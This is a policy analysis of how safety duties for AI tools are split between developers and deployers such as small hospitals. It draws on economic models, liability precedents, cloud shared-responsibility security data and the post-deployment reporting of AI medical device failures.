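The model treats the two parties' efforts as interchangeable, which is wrong for many AI failures. Training nurses cannot make up for a defect in the tool's risk model, so a duty on the hospital gives the developer little reason to stop looking for such defects. The duty is more likely to reduce the developer's effort when failures come from a mismatch between the tool and the hospital. If every hospital had to run a silent trial, a developer might stop testing its tool at hospitals with slow laboratories.

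Laufer and colleagues also studied a version with two attributes, safety and performance. Weak floors on the deployer could still backfire. In their examples with a floor on the deployer alone, the developer worked only on performance and left safety to the deployer.

A second assumption is that a safer product always earns more. The small hospital can hardly tell a tool with 80% sensitivity from one with 65%, so it is unlikely to pay extra for the better one. If revenue did not depend on safety, neither party in the model would invest in safety without a rule, and no floor could make the product less safe. That would strengthen the case for regulation.

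Better information might also make safety more profitable. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two companies that adapt the same AI model and compete for customers. In this setting, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, while those that strengthen competition on price do so only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Quality here doesn't specifically mean safety, but the result suggests that developers would compete harder on safety if hospitals could compare their test results. The two companies earn less under such policies, so they may resist them.

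The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rule or leaves the market. In the NHS data, deployers had completed their own safety assessment for only about 22% of deployments. Suppose deployers who ignore the rule behave as if it did not exist. With a floor of 0.38, the developer would then stop work only if it expected about 96% of deployers to comply. At 22% compliance it would carry on as before, and the rule would do neither harm nor good. With a floor of 0.49 and the same compliance, the developer would reduce its contribution from 0.25 to 0.195, and average safety would fall from 0.50 to about 0.455.

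The model assumes that the deployer can improve the product, and this assumption fits a small hospital worse than any of the others. The hospital can fix its data feeds and train its staff, but it can only accept or refuse the software. If the deployer can't improve the product, safety in the model is 0.25 with no rule. A floor of 0.38 on the hospital then bars it from using anything less safe, so the developer has to reach 0.38 to make a sale, and it still makes a small profit. The same floor reduced safety when the deployer could improve the product, but here it raises safety because it works as a purchasing standard.

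But a purchasing standard works only if the hospital is willing to go without the tool and has evidence of whether the tool meets the standard. A small hospital would have to get that evidence from someone else, and without it the duty mostly gives the authorities someone to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects to this kind of arrangement on legal grounds, arguing that naming a customer as the owner of an AI system does not in itself make the customer responsible for parts it cannot control.

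### Rules for companies that adapt a model

The product developer sits between the model developer and the hospital. It fits the theoretical model better than the hospital does because it can change the software. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks such companies create by modifying a general-purpose model.

| Approach | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | The regulator can act directly against a risky change. Companies know what they have to do, and registration tells the regulator who they are. | The rules cover many more companies and burden small ones most. Some companies may lack the access or information to find the risks. |
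| Make the original developer manage the risks | Fewer companies face regulation, and some developers already restrict or monitor changes to their models. | The regulator may be unable to stop a harmful change. The developer cannot foresee every change, and may ban useful ones or monitor customers too closely. |
| Issue guidance or clarify negligence law | Governments can try out requirements before making them compulsory, and courts can deal with risks that nobody foresaw. | Many companies may ignore guidance. Injured people struggle to prove fault, and the law develops slowly. |

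Their main objection to direct regulation is the number of companies involved. By late 2023, more than 18,000 organisations were using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models. Small companies might leave the market, or break the rules because they lack resources and don't expect to be caught. If thousands of companies had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them well, or enough regulators to read them. The NHS has had much the same trouble with its own assessments.

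If the law restricted only the original developer, that company could set up a subsidiary to make the prohibited changes. Most controls also fail once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, because the developer can no longer see or prevent changes to it.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both original developers and the companies that modify their models. They say any rules for the original developer should require it to consider how others might modify its model. They would keep direct duties in reserve for a small group of companies that modify an already regulated model. These duties would apply to a company that knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe its changes could create unacceptable risk. The company would have to register and show that it had not raised the risk too far or had brought it under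 control.

This is more cautious than the strong floors on both parties that work best in Laufer and colleagues' model. Much of the difference comes from enforcement, which costs nothing in the model but would be expensive with thousands of small companies. Williams and colleagues are also mainly concerned with severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A product developer that adapts a model to read nurses' notes would probably fall outside their reserve duties, even if its product misread many of them, so a hospital would still depend on device law to catch those errors.

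### Small aircraft, factories and coal mines

Laufer and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations, so the best evidence on how people respond comes from other industries. In 1994 the US Congress ended most product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. The makers could do little to change the safety of aircraft they had built so long before, so any sudden change in accidents would have to come from owners and pilots, who could no longer expect compensation from the maker.

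Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied accidents among 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Allowing for age, model and year, they found that the chance of an accident fell by about 11% when the maker's liability ended. The drop was almost the same among aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no drop. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

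Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. A later version of the study, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), reports a 13.6% fall in accidents and attributes it largely to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew.

The makers' liability had apparently made pilots less careful. This differs from Laufer and colleagues' model, in which a minimum safety standard for the developer does not reduce the deployer's effort. One reason may be that liability compensates the user after an accident, while a safety standard does not. A hospital would then have more reason to take less care when a developer promises to cover its losses than when a regulator inspects the developer. Hospitals may also respond differently from pilots, who risk their own lives, because patients suffer most of the harm from a bad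 tool. The makers' effort was fixed, so the study cannot show how much safety their liability had added when they designed the aircraft.

In a second case, both parties could change their behaviour. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 US states made employers compensate workers for accidents at work, whoever was at fault. According to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), this gave employers more reason to prevent accidents but left workers with less to lose from them. Studies they cite found that fatal accident rates fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. Fishback and Kantor suspect the results differed because prevention cost employers different amounts in the two industries.

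If they are right, a duty helps most when the party that bears it can prevent the harm cheaply. Shared defects in AI products resemble the factory accidents, because a developer can fix them once for every customer. Misuse may be more like the accidents in the mines, because making developers pay for it could increase harm if hospitals cut back on training and supervision by more than a better screen design could offset.

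The EU's rights assessments could provide a more direct test after December 2027, because public bodies will have to assess recruitment tools before using them and most private employers will not. Researchers could compare developers that sell mainly to public bodies with those that sell mainly to private employers. If the first group began doing less bias testing than the second, the duty on deployers would probably be leading developers to test less.

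## Shared responsibility in cloud security

Cloud providers have already tried something similar. Under the shared responsibility model, they publish lists of the security tasks they do and the tasks they leave to customers. Several have since taken over tasks that many customers neglected, usually by changing a product's default settings, and there are counts of some of the results.

### Who secures what

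Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, splits security work with its customers under its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS secures the buildings, hardware, network and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers, which it calls security "of" the cloud. Customers secure their data, user accounts and the settings they choose, which AWS calls security "in" the cloud.

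The division of responsibility depends on the kind of service. To run its deterioration tool in the cloud, the small hospital could rent machines and install everything itself, use a managed platform and install only the tool, or pay for finished software that staff open in a browser. The table combines AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud's descriptions of the division.

| Task | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
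|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings, hardware and physical network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the application | Customer | Both | Mostly provider |
| Decide who can log in and what they can see | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Protect and classify the data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

In practice, the categories are less clear-cut than in the table. Google lists its file storage with rented infrastructure, where most of the security work falls to the customer. AWS describes its file storage, S3, as a service for which it runs the operating system and the platform. A hospital that switched from one to the other would have to read the terms for each service, because it could not infer its responsibilities from the category name.

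Microsoft argues that the cloud helps organisations with few resources, since those that run their own servers tend to leave security tasks undone at every level. This argument has become stronger in 2026. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that the median cloud service had four serious known software flaws in February and 16 in November, after AI models began finding flaws much faster. A customer that rents machines must fix the flaws in whatever it installs on them, so its workload can grow fourfold even if the division of tasks stays the same.

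Customers were already slow to patch their software. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median fix took 43 days. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes criminals who needed only about 48 hours after a flaw in a popular web framework was disclosed to exploit it. When a hospital buys finished software, the provider does most of this patching.

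A small organisation that uses cloud services still has to manage accounts and settings, and it can get those wrong. Google admits that its customers need an in-depth understanding of every service they use, and that the shared responsibility model "stops short" of helping them achieve better security. Dark Reading's *Why Shared Fate Is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* adds that customers often do not know who should adjust the default settings.

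### How cloud failures divide

Recent studies differ widely on how attackers get in. Google Cloud's report covers incidents among its own customers and, separately, cases that Mandiant, its incident response business, handled across all the major clouds. Verizon's figures cover breaches of every kind, in the cloud or not.

| Incidents | Software flaws | Weak or stolen credentials | Misconfiguration |
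|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud customers, first half of 2025 | 2.9% | 47.1% | 29.4% |
| Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 21% |
| Mandiant's cloud cases, second half of 2025 | 2% | 21% | 7% |
| Verizon's breaches, late 2024 to late 2025 | 31% | 13% | Excluded |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Mandiant's 21% covers only credentials that attackers had already stolen. The figure is 83% if phishing, impersonation by phone and other abuses of identity are included. Verizon's 13% covers only breaches that began with credential abuse. Descope, which sells login software, reports that credentials played some part in 39% of the breaches and that the recent fall was mostly due to a change of method. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attackers in more than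 90% of its cases. Mandiant's figure for misconfiguration is 7% because Mandiant counts only how attackers got in, while Palo Alto Networks counts anything that made the attack easier.

Small samples may explain some of the rest. Google gives no sample sizes, but its percentages would fit as few as 34 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 81 in the second. With samples that small, the 95% confidence interval for misconfiguration would be about 17% to 46% in the first half and 14% to 31% in the second. The fall from 29.4% to 21% could then easily be chance, although Google takes it as a sign that automated safeguards are working. The rise in software flaws is too large to dismiss as chance.

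None of these studies has a category for faults by the cloud provider, so they cannot show what share of failures providers cause. Google reports that the attacks on software flaws did not involve a breach of its core infrastructure, but it was reporting on itself and describes its data as a subset of the activity it observed.

A division between two parties also leaves out everyone else with access. In 21% of Mandiant's cases, attackers came in through a third party the victim trusted. In one campaign, attackers used access tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, an add-on application, to copy data from its users' Salesforce accounts. An AI product may need similar access to a hospital's records. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 10% of the connections AWS customers had set up for outside suppliers let the supplier take over the account or read all its data.

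### The forecast that customers would cause 99% of failures

The most repeated claim on this subject is probably a prediction from Gartner, a technology research firm, that "through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault." *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019) lists the prediction without giving any data or defining fault. The article was written mainly to persuade technology managers that exaggerated fears about cloud providers were holding them back.

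Gartner had made similar forecasts before and kept moving the end date. IT World Canada's *Why cloud security is everyone's business* quotes a forecast of 95% through 2020, Gartner (2018) predicted at least 95% through 2022, and Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* quotes at least 99% through 2023. The incident studies cannot confirm any of these forecasts because they do not count providers' faults.

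Even if the forecast was right, customers should not necessarily do more of the work. The 99% felt right to Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst, but he took it as evidence of a problem. In Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), he asks whether the companies that build the cloud or those that use it have more money, knowledge and staff to deal with difficult security problems. He also points out that a customer could lower its share of the blame by choosing an incompetent provider, which would make more mistakes of its own.

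The share of failures that are customers' fault also doesn't measure how many failures a default causes. Suppose 10,000 customers store files with a provider whose storage is open to the internet unless they close it, and 5% forget, causing 500 leaks. If the storage were closed by default and 0.5% of customers opened it by mistake, there would be 50 leaks. Customers are at fault for every leak in both cases, but the open default leads to 450 more.

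Datadog's 2024 study found that more than a quarter of the clusters on one AWS service for running applications kept no audit logs, which were off by default. On Google Cloud, a third of virtual machines had sensitive permissions because they used a default account with broad access. Customers could have changed both settings, so these count as the customers' failures under the shared responsibility model.

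### Public storage at Amazon and Microsoft

AWS's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. New buckets had always been private, but a customer could make one public by mistake while trying to share a file. In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides such mistakes. It was on by default for buckets created through the AWS website, but not for those created by customers' programs.

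AWS's *Heads-Up* describes how AWS closed this gap in April 2023. Every new bucket now blocks public access by default, however the customer creates it. Anyone who needs a public bucket can remove the block with a separate command. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states that existing buckets would not change.

Microsoft made a similar change for storage accounts created after November 2023. Datadog measured both services, along with a safer way for AWS machines to obtain credentials, among thousands of organisations that use its monitoring products.

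| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets with public access blocked | 73% | 79% |
| S3 buckets open to the public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Microsoft storage containers open to the public | 5% | 2.6% |
| AWS machines that enforce safer credentials, average per organisation | 25% | 47% |

The share of S3 buckets with the lock rose, but the share open to the public stayed almost the same. Datadog published its 2023 figures in November, seven months after Amazon's change, so both sets of figures probably date from after it. The comparison would then miss any early fall in the share of public buckets.

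There are other reasons to expect a small effect. Most new buckets were private anyway or already had the lock because customers created them on the website. Buckets that were public by mistake before April 2023 stayed public. Still, if customers had made no more buckets public, the public share should have fallen as the total grew. With 20% more buckets, for example, it would have fallen from 1.5% to 1.25%. So either the total grew very little or customers kept making some buckets public, perhaps on purpose.

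Many public buckets are public on purpose because they hold website images or files for download. According to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*, the security firm Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage. Combined with Datadog's 1.48%, that would mean about one S3 bucket in 750 was both public and sensitive, although the two firms studied different customers. The lock is meant to prevent leaks of sensitive data, which could have become much rarer or more common without visibly changing the 1.48%.

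Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that only 2% of S3 buckets were public, but 36% of the organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket.

Microsoft's result looks much better, because the public share of its containers fell from 5% to 2.6% between Datadog's two studies, and the default changed in the same period. But the new default probably doesn't explain the whole drop. It applied only to new accounts, so it could have caused the drop by itself only if the number of containers had nearly doubled in a year and none of the new ones were public. Probably some customers also closed or deleted old public containers, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

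Two years after Amazon's change, adoption of these locks was levelling off, according to Tafani-Dereeper (2025) in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*. One would expect this from a default that covers only new storage, because old buckets can last for years and their owners have to fix them by hand.

### A safer setting that customers left off

The last row of the table shows most clearly what customers do without a default. A program on a rented AWS machine can request temporary credentials from an internal service and use them to reach the customer's data. With the original version of this service, an attacker who tricked a web application into fetching an internal address could get the credentials too. A newer version, IMDSv2, adds a step that usually blocks this kind of attack, but the protection is complete only if the customer blocks the old version.

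In 2024, customers had blocked the old version on 32% of all machines. Programs on 70% of machines had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, so customers could have blocked the old one there without breaking anything. On more than half of those machines, they had not done so.

AWS began changing the default in late 2022 with a popular version of its operating system, and in March 2024 it let customers enforce the safer setting for all new machines in a region. Among machines launched in the two weeks before Datadog collected its data, 42% enforced the setting, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. The new default may not explain all of this difference, because newer machines also run newer software and may belong to more careful teams. Adoption still varied widely between organisations, with 22% enforcing the setting on none of their machines and 23% on all of them.

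For a small hospital, this is more informative than the storage figures. Its IT worker may never have heard of the setting, and a written duty to enable it would not change that, but a machine that arrives with the setting on still protects the hospital.

### Logins at Microsoft

Login security used to depend on each customer in the same way. Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as approval on a phone, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone. Verizon found that 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure without multi-factor login, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*.

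Telling organisations about the problem helps only partly. Verizon also found that suppliers with missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts fixed half of the individual problems within a month, but only 23% of these suppliers fixed them all. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. The company that sells a hospital its AI tool is usually a cloud customer too, so the hospital's data may depend on settings that neither the hospital nor the cloud provider controls.

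In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults for new customers of its online services. These settings require every user to register for multi-factor login and administrators to use it each time, and they block older login methods that cannot support it. An administrator can turn the defaults off. In 2022 Microsoft reported that organisations with security defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole. It then began to enable them for older organisations that had never changed their login settings.

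An 80% reduction would be a much larger effect than anything in the storage data, but the comparison is between different organisations. New customers have fewer forgotten accounts and fewer passwords that criminals already hold. Large organisations with complicated systems often replace the defaults with their own rules, and they may attract more attacks. But the comparison group included the organisations with security defaults, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. The rollout to older organisations offered a better test, since Microsoft could have compared each group just before and after it turned the defaults on.

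### Snowflake after the 2024 thefts

Snowflake runs a platform where customers store and analyse large amounts of data. TechRepublic's *Verizon’s Data Breach Report Findings* recounts that attackers began logging in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords in April 2024. PYMNTS's *30% of Data Breaches Involve Victims’ Third-Party Suppliers and Vendors* reports that more than 160 companies were affected, including AT&T and Santander.

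Mandiant found no sign that the attackers had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The attackers had bought or collected passwords that malware had stolen from people's computers, in some cases years earlier, and used them to log in to accounts without multi-factor authentication. Under the shared responsibility model, the customers were responsible for the failure.

Yet more than 160 customers had made the same omission, which the product's design made easy. Snowflake offered multi-factor login, but each user had to sign up for it, and administrators had no simple way to require it of everyone. Even a security officer who knew what was needed could have had to rely on hundreds of colleagues to sign up.

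Snowflake gave administrators that power in July 2024. From October 2024 it required multi-factor login by default for human users in all new customer accounts. It then announced that it would phase out password-only logins for existing customers too, originally by November 2025. This went further than Amazon's change to storage, which did not affect existing buckets. It also took longer, because customers had programs that logged in with passwords and would have stopped working if Snowflake had made the change immediately.

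There is little evidence of how well Snowflake's new rules worked. Google Cloud reports that criminals were still copying data out of customers' Snowflake databases in the second half of 2025, so the rules did not end the thefts. But the report gives no number, and the group it names often gets past multi-factor login by phoning an IT help desk and pretending to be an employee. To measure the effect, Snowflake would have to publish how many accounts attackers broke into before and after each stage, including accounts of customers it had not yet moved to the new rules.

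Attackers also adapt, which makes before-and-after counts harder to interpret. Google suggests its secure defaults may have pushed criminals from weak passwords towards software flaws. If so, a fall in stolen passwords overstates the harm prevented, because some attackers got in through software flaws instead.

### The Exchange Online intrusion of 2023

In the summer of 2023, a security failure at Microsoft led to an intrusion into Exchange Online that customers could not have prevented. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its investigation in 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

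Hackers linked to China obtained a secret key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. With it, they could forge tokens and read email without logging in, so multi-factor login did not stop them. Microsoft should have retired the key by then, but it had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for organisations too. The hackers read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

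On 15 June 2023, the US State Department detected the hack, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department could detect it because it paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of which emails had been opened and how. Its security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual entries in that log, and when the rule raised an alert, they reported it to Microsoft. By then the hackers had taken about 60,000 emails from the department.

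The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. It could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, because Microsoft did not know.

One careful customer protected the others. If each of the 22 organisations had a 10% chance of noticing the intrusion, and these chances were independent, there was a 90% chance that at least one would notice. An attack on a single small organisation would have had a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Customers on the cheaper licence could not have seen the evidence. They depended on another customer to find the intrusion, and then on Microsoft to work out who else was affected and tell them.

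After criticism, Microsoft gave the more detailed logs to customers on standard licences at no extra cost and doubled the normal storage period to 180 days. This removed one obstacle for small organisations, but the State Department had both the logs and staff who knew what to look for in them. A hospital with one IT worker would also need the provider to write the alert rule.

The same problem could easily arise with AI tools. If the developer of the deterioration tool charges extra for a record of every score, its inputs and the software version, the small hospital will probably go without. It could not then show that an update had made the scores worse, even if a nurse suspected it.

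### Carrying the model over to AI services

Cloud companies have begun to divide responsibility for AI in the same way. Microsoft separates an AI service into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use that application. Microsoft is responsible for securing the infrastructure, hosting the model and providing safeguards on the platform. Customers are accountable for how they apply AI, which includes protecting sensitive data, complying with the law and reducing the risk of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a document.

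The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, went into more detail in its 2025 AI Controls Matrix, which assigns 243 controls among cloud providers, model developers, companies that build services or applications on the models, and the customers who use the result. This fits the small hospital better than a two-party division, because its tool involves a model developer, a product developer and probably a cloud provider.

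A list of duties may not be enough, as prompt injection shows. The hospital can limit which documents the tool reads and what it is allowed to do afterwards, but it cannot make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions. Unlike turning on multi-factor login, which a cloud customer can do alone, reducing prompt injection depends on how well the developer did its part.

Some AI services also repeat the old mistake of insecure defaults. Datadog's 2026 study found that Microsoft's AI services on Azure create permanent access keys by default, and that 97% of the organisations using them keep this setting. Anyone who steals such a key can use the service at the customer's expense until someone cancels the key. On Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, 17% of organisations use permanent keys. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts organisations where the keys exist and the second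 counts those that use them, but they suggest how much defaults matter.

The 97% also indicates what a good default could achieve. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need the same protective setting. If only 23% fully make the change themselves, as with the suppliers in Verizon's data, 230 are protected. If the developer turns the setting on and only 3% of hospitals turn it off, 970 are protected. The 970 is optimistic, because leaving an unsafe key in place is convenient and keeping a safe setting often is not. Even if a third of the hospitals turned the setting off, about 667 would be protected, nearly three times the original 230.

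### Which AI settings could have a default?

These examples all concern security settings, most of which should be the same for nearly every customer. AWS could block public access to new storage buckets by default because it believed most applications didn't need it. An AI tool's accuracy depends on the hospital's patients, laboratory and records, so a developer cannot ensure it with a default setting. Still, some parts of the deterioration tool are more like storage settings than others.

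| Feature of the tool | Would one setting suit most hospitals? | Sensible starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Record of scores, inputs and software version | Yes | On, at no extra charge |
| Warning when a score rests on missing or old results | Yes, though the time limit may vary | On |
| Period of silent running before staff see alerts | Yes, though its length may vary | On, with a count of alerts at the end |
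| Score that triggers an alert | No | None until the hospital has seen that count |
| Who responds to an alert | No | The hospital decides |

The developer could set up the measures in the first three rows once and protect every customer, including those that never read the manual. These measures deal with much of what a small hospital is likely to miss, such as a slow laboratory or a broken data feed, but the hospital would still have to look at the results.

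When an AI developer corrects a faulty calculation, the benefit should last until the data or the product changes because, unlike in cloud security, there are no criminals looking for another way in.

The analogy with cloud security does not hold for the alert threshold. Michigan and Emory needed such different thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model that no single default would have suited both.

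The difference lies partly in how each wrong default is discovered. A customer that needs a public bucket gets an error message the first time it tries to share a file, and can remove the lock that day. If a hospital's threshold is wrong, the tool still starts up normally and shows a plausible list of patients, with no error message to indicate that some of the sickest are missing.

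## Finding failures after deployment

When a tool gives no sign that it is wrong, somebody has to notice the effects on patients. Suppose an update to the deterioration tool introduces a bug that makes it treat missing blood results as normal. One night it gives a low score to a patient who needs intensive care by morning. A clinician has to notice that something went wrong, trace it to the tool and report it. The developer or a regulator then has to connect that report with others, and a fix has to reach every hospital.

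### From the ward to a report

The first step can fail because patients deteriorate unexpectedly with or without a tool, so the night team may not notice anything unusual about a case in which the tool failed. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. A small survey like this can't give an error rate, but the share of unsure respondents suggests that AI errors can be hard to recognise.

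A clinician who does go back to the score can rarely tell from one patient whether the tool was at fault. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single clinician is likely to see all 100 results.

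Reporting also takes time, and many failures don't seem worth reporting. Doctors who find a triage tool useless will probably ignore it, as Babic and colleagues point out, and nobody outside the department will hear about it. US device law requires manufacturers, importers and healthcare facilities to report certain events, but manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports in the analysis that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, while hospitals and other facilities filed 11.

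Products outside device law may have no mandatory reporting. ECRI raised this gap with Congress in April 2026, according to *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency* (Pennic, 2026). Respondents to ECRI's survey encountered ambient scribes more often than any other AI tool, and many ambient scribes fall outside device law.

### What the FDA's database can record

The FDA collects reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each report goes into one of three main categories: death, injury or malfunction. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a repeat would probably kill or seriously hurt someone. The system dates from a time when most devices were hardware, such as stents and hip implants.

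Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on a sample of 823 AI devices. All of the reports lacked the location of the event, compared with 90% for devices in general. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. Without locations, nobody searching the database could tell if, for example, most complaints about a tool came from hospitals with slow laboratories.

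The database also has no field for drift, or for a tool that works well overall but badly for one group of patients. Both are patterns across many patients, but each report describes a single event. Kopanitsa followed an intensive-care model whose calibration worsened steadily for up to two years, but no single day's scores would have counted as a malfunction.

The existing categories can mislead too. Two of the 943 reports were filed as deaths. In both cases, a relative had told the maker of a blood glucose monitor that a user had died, with no indication that the monitor was involved. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer traced the error to one of its analysts and found no fault in the software. The cause doesn't change the harm to the patient, but it determines whether the company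 should retrain its analysts or repair its code.

Reports on AI medical devices often contain too little detail to tell whether a problem was related to the AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and classed 108 (25.2%) as potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) had too little information to classify.

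### Why few reports may mean little reporting

Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for the 691 AI devices they studied: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All the reports concerned 36 devices, so the other 655 (94.8%) had none.

Those 655 devices may be safe, or their users may not have recognised or reported problems. The recall data favour the second explanation for at least some of them. Manufacturers recalled 40 of the 691 devices, and 26 of those had no adverse-event report. Ren and colleagues found much the same. Lin and colleagues may also have missed some reports, because they matched reports to devices using identifiers, such as authorisation numbers, that many reports omit.

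Reports are somewhat informative, since manufacturers recalled 38.9% of the devices with reports and only 4.0% of those without. But a company that looks hard for faults will both file more reports and recall more products, so diligence may explain part of this difference. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about their own sample, in which fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of reports. At the other extreme, a remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports, both for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. A hospital that chose between products by their number of reports could easily pick the more dangerous one.

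### Device faults and use errors

The analysis of 266 reports separates problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Device problems caused more harm in total, but a reported use problem was about four times as likely to have harmed someone (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

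Neither result transfers easily to the deterioration tool. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, and many of the device problems were mechanical, such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm's errors. The 56% figure is probably too high a measure of the danger of misuse, because staff who make a harmless slip rarely report it.

The dividing line is also debatable. A home monitor gave five people a reading of normal heart rhythm while they were having heart attacks. The manufacturer blamed the users because the labelling stated, correctly, that the product could not detect heart attacks. A critic could reply that a frightened person will naturally take "normal" to mean safe, and that the manufacturer should have designed the screen with that in mind. The same argument could arise over a nurse who treats a low deterioration score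 as an all-clear.

### One report among a thousand hospitals

Shared reports can protect hospitals that would never have found a defect themselves. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the deterioration tool, and the bug causes each of them to miss one patient a year. At each hospital, there is a 10% chance that staff notice the score was wrong. If they notice, there is a 10% chance that they suspect the tool, and if they suspect it, a 20% chance that they report it. Each hospital therefore has a 0.2% chance of reporting the bug in a given year.

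If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 0.2% chance of finding a bug in a given year, and they report what they find, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86%. If that report leads to a warning, all 1,000 benefit. If hospitals don't share their findings, each would take 500 years on average to find the bug.

Patients may already have been harmed by the time of the first report. Only one missed patient in 500 leads to a report, so the tool misses 500 patients on average before anyone reports it. With 1,000 hospitals, that takes about six months. More hospitals would shorten the wait but leave the average at 500. To reduce the average, staff have to get better at spotting the failure. If a warning about missing blood results raised their chance of noticing from 10% to 50%, the average would fall to 100.

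The 86% is also optimistic. The developer may take a single report for a fluke and wait for three, but the chance of getting three within a year is only 32%. Hospitals are also not fully independent, because a defect that is hard to see on one ward is usually hard to see on all of them. If half of all defects were invisible to every hospital and each hospital had a 0.4% chance of reporting each of the rest, the average chance per hospital would still be 0.2%, but the chance of at least one report would drop to 49%. Sharing also does little for a mismatch that affects only one hospital, since no other hospital has the same fault to report.

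ECRI has run a shared reporting network for device problems since 1972 and opened it to AI errors in August 2026. The service is free and confidential and covers AI tools as well as AI devices. ECRI investigates each report, tells the person who sent it what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of any safety risk. That makes it a better fit than MAUDE for a small hospital that suspects a problem but has nobody to investigate it, though the hospital still has to notice a possible problem before it can report one.

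### Getting the correction to every hospital

A warning has to reach the people who use the product. ECRI has long complained about how warnings are communicated to patients who use devices at home, and its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* ranks recall communication failures for home diabetes technology fourth. ECRI supports the FDA's expanded pilot programme of early alerts, which should get warnings to hospitals and patients sooner.

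Software should be easier to correct, because a developer that runs the tool on its own servers can fix it for every hospital at once. Where each hospital runs its own copy, someone has to install the update, and more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after its replacement came out. An update corrects only future scores, so each hospital still has to find any current patients whom the faulty version scored too low, which is hard without a record of scores and versions.

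### What hospitals, device makers and patients wanted

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for views on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists the six areas the agency asked about, including performance measures, data sources and the events that should trigger a closer look. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA received more than 100 comments and that hospitals, device makers and patients disagreed about who should measure performance.

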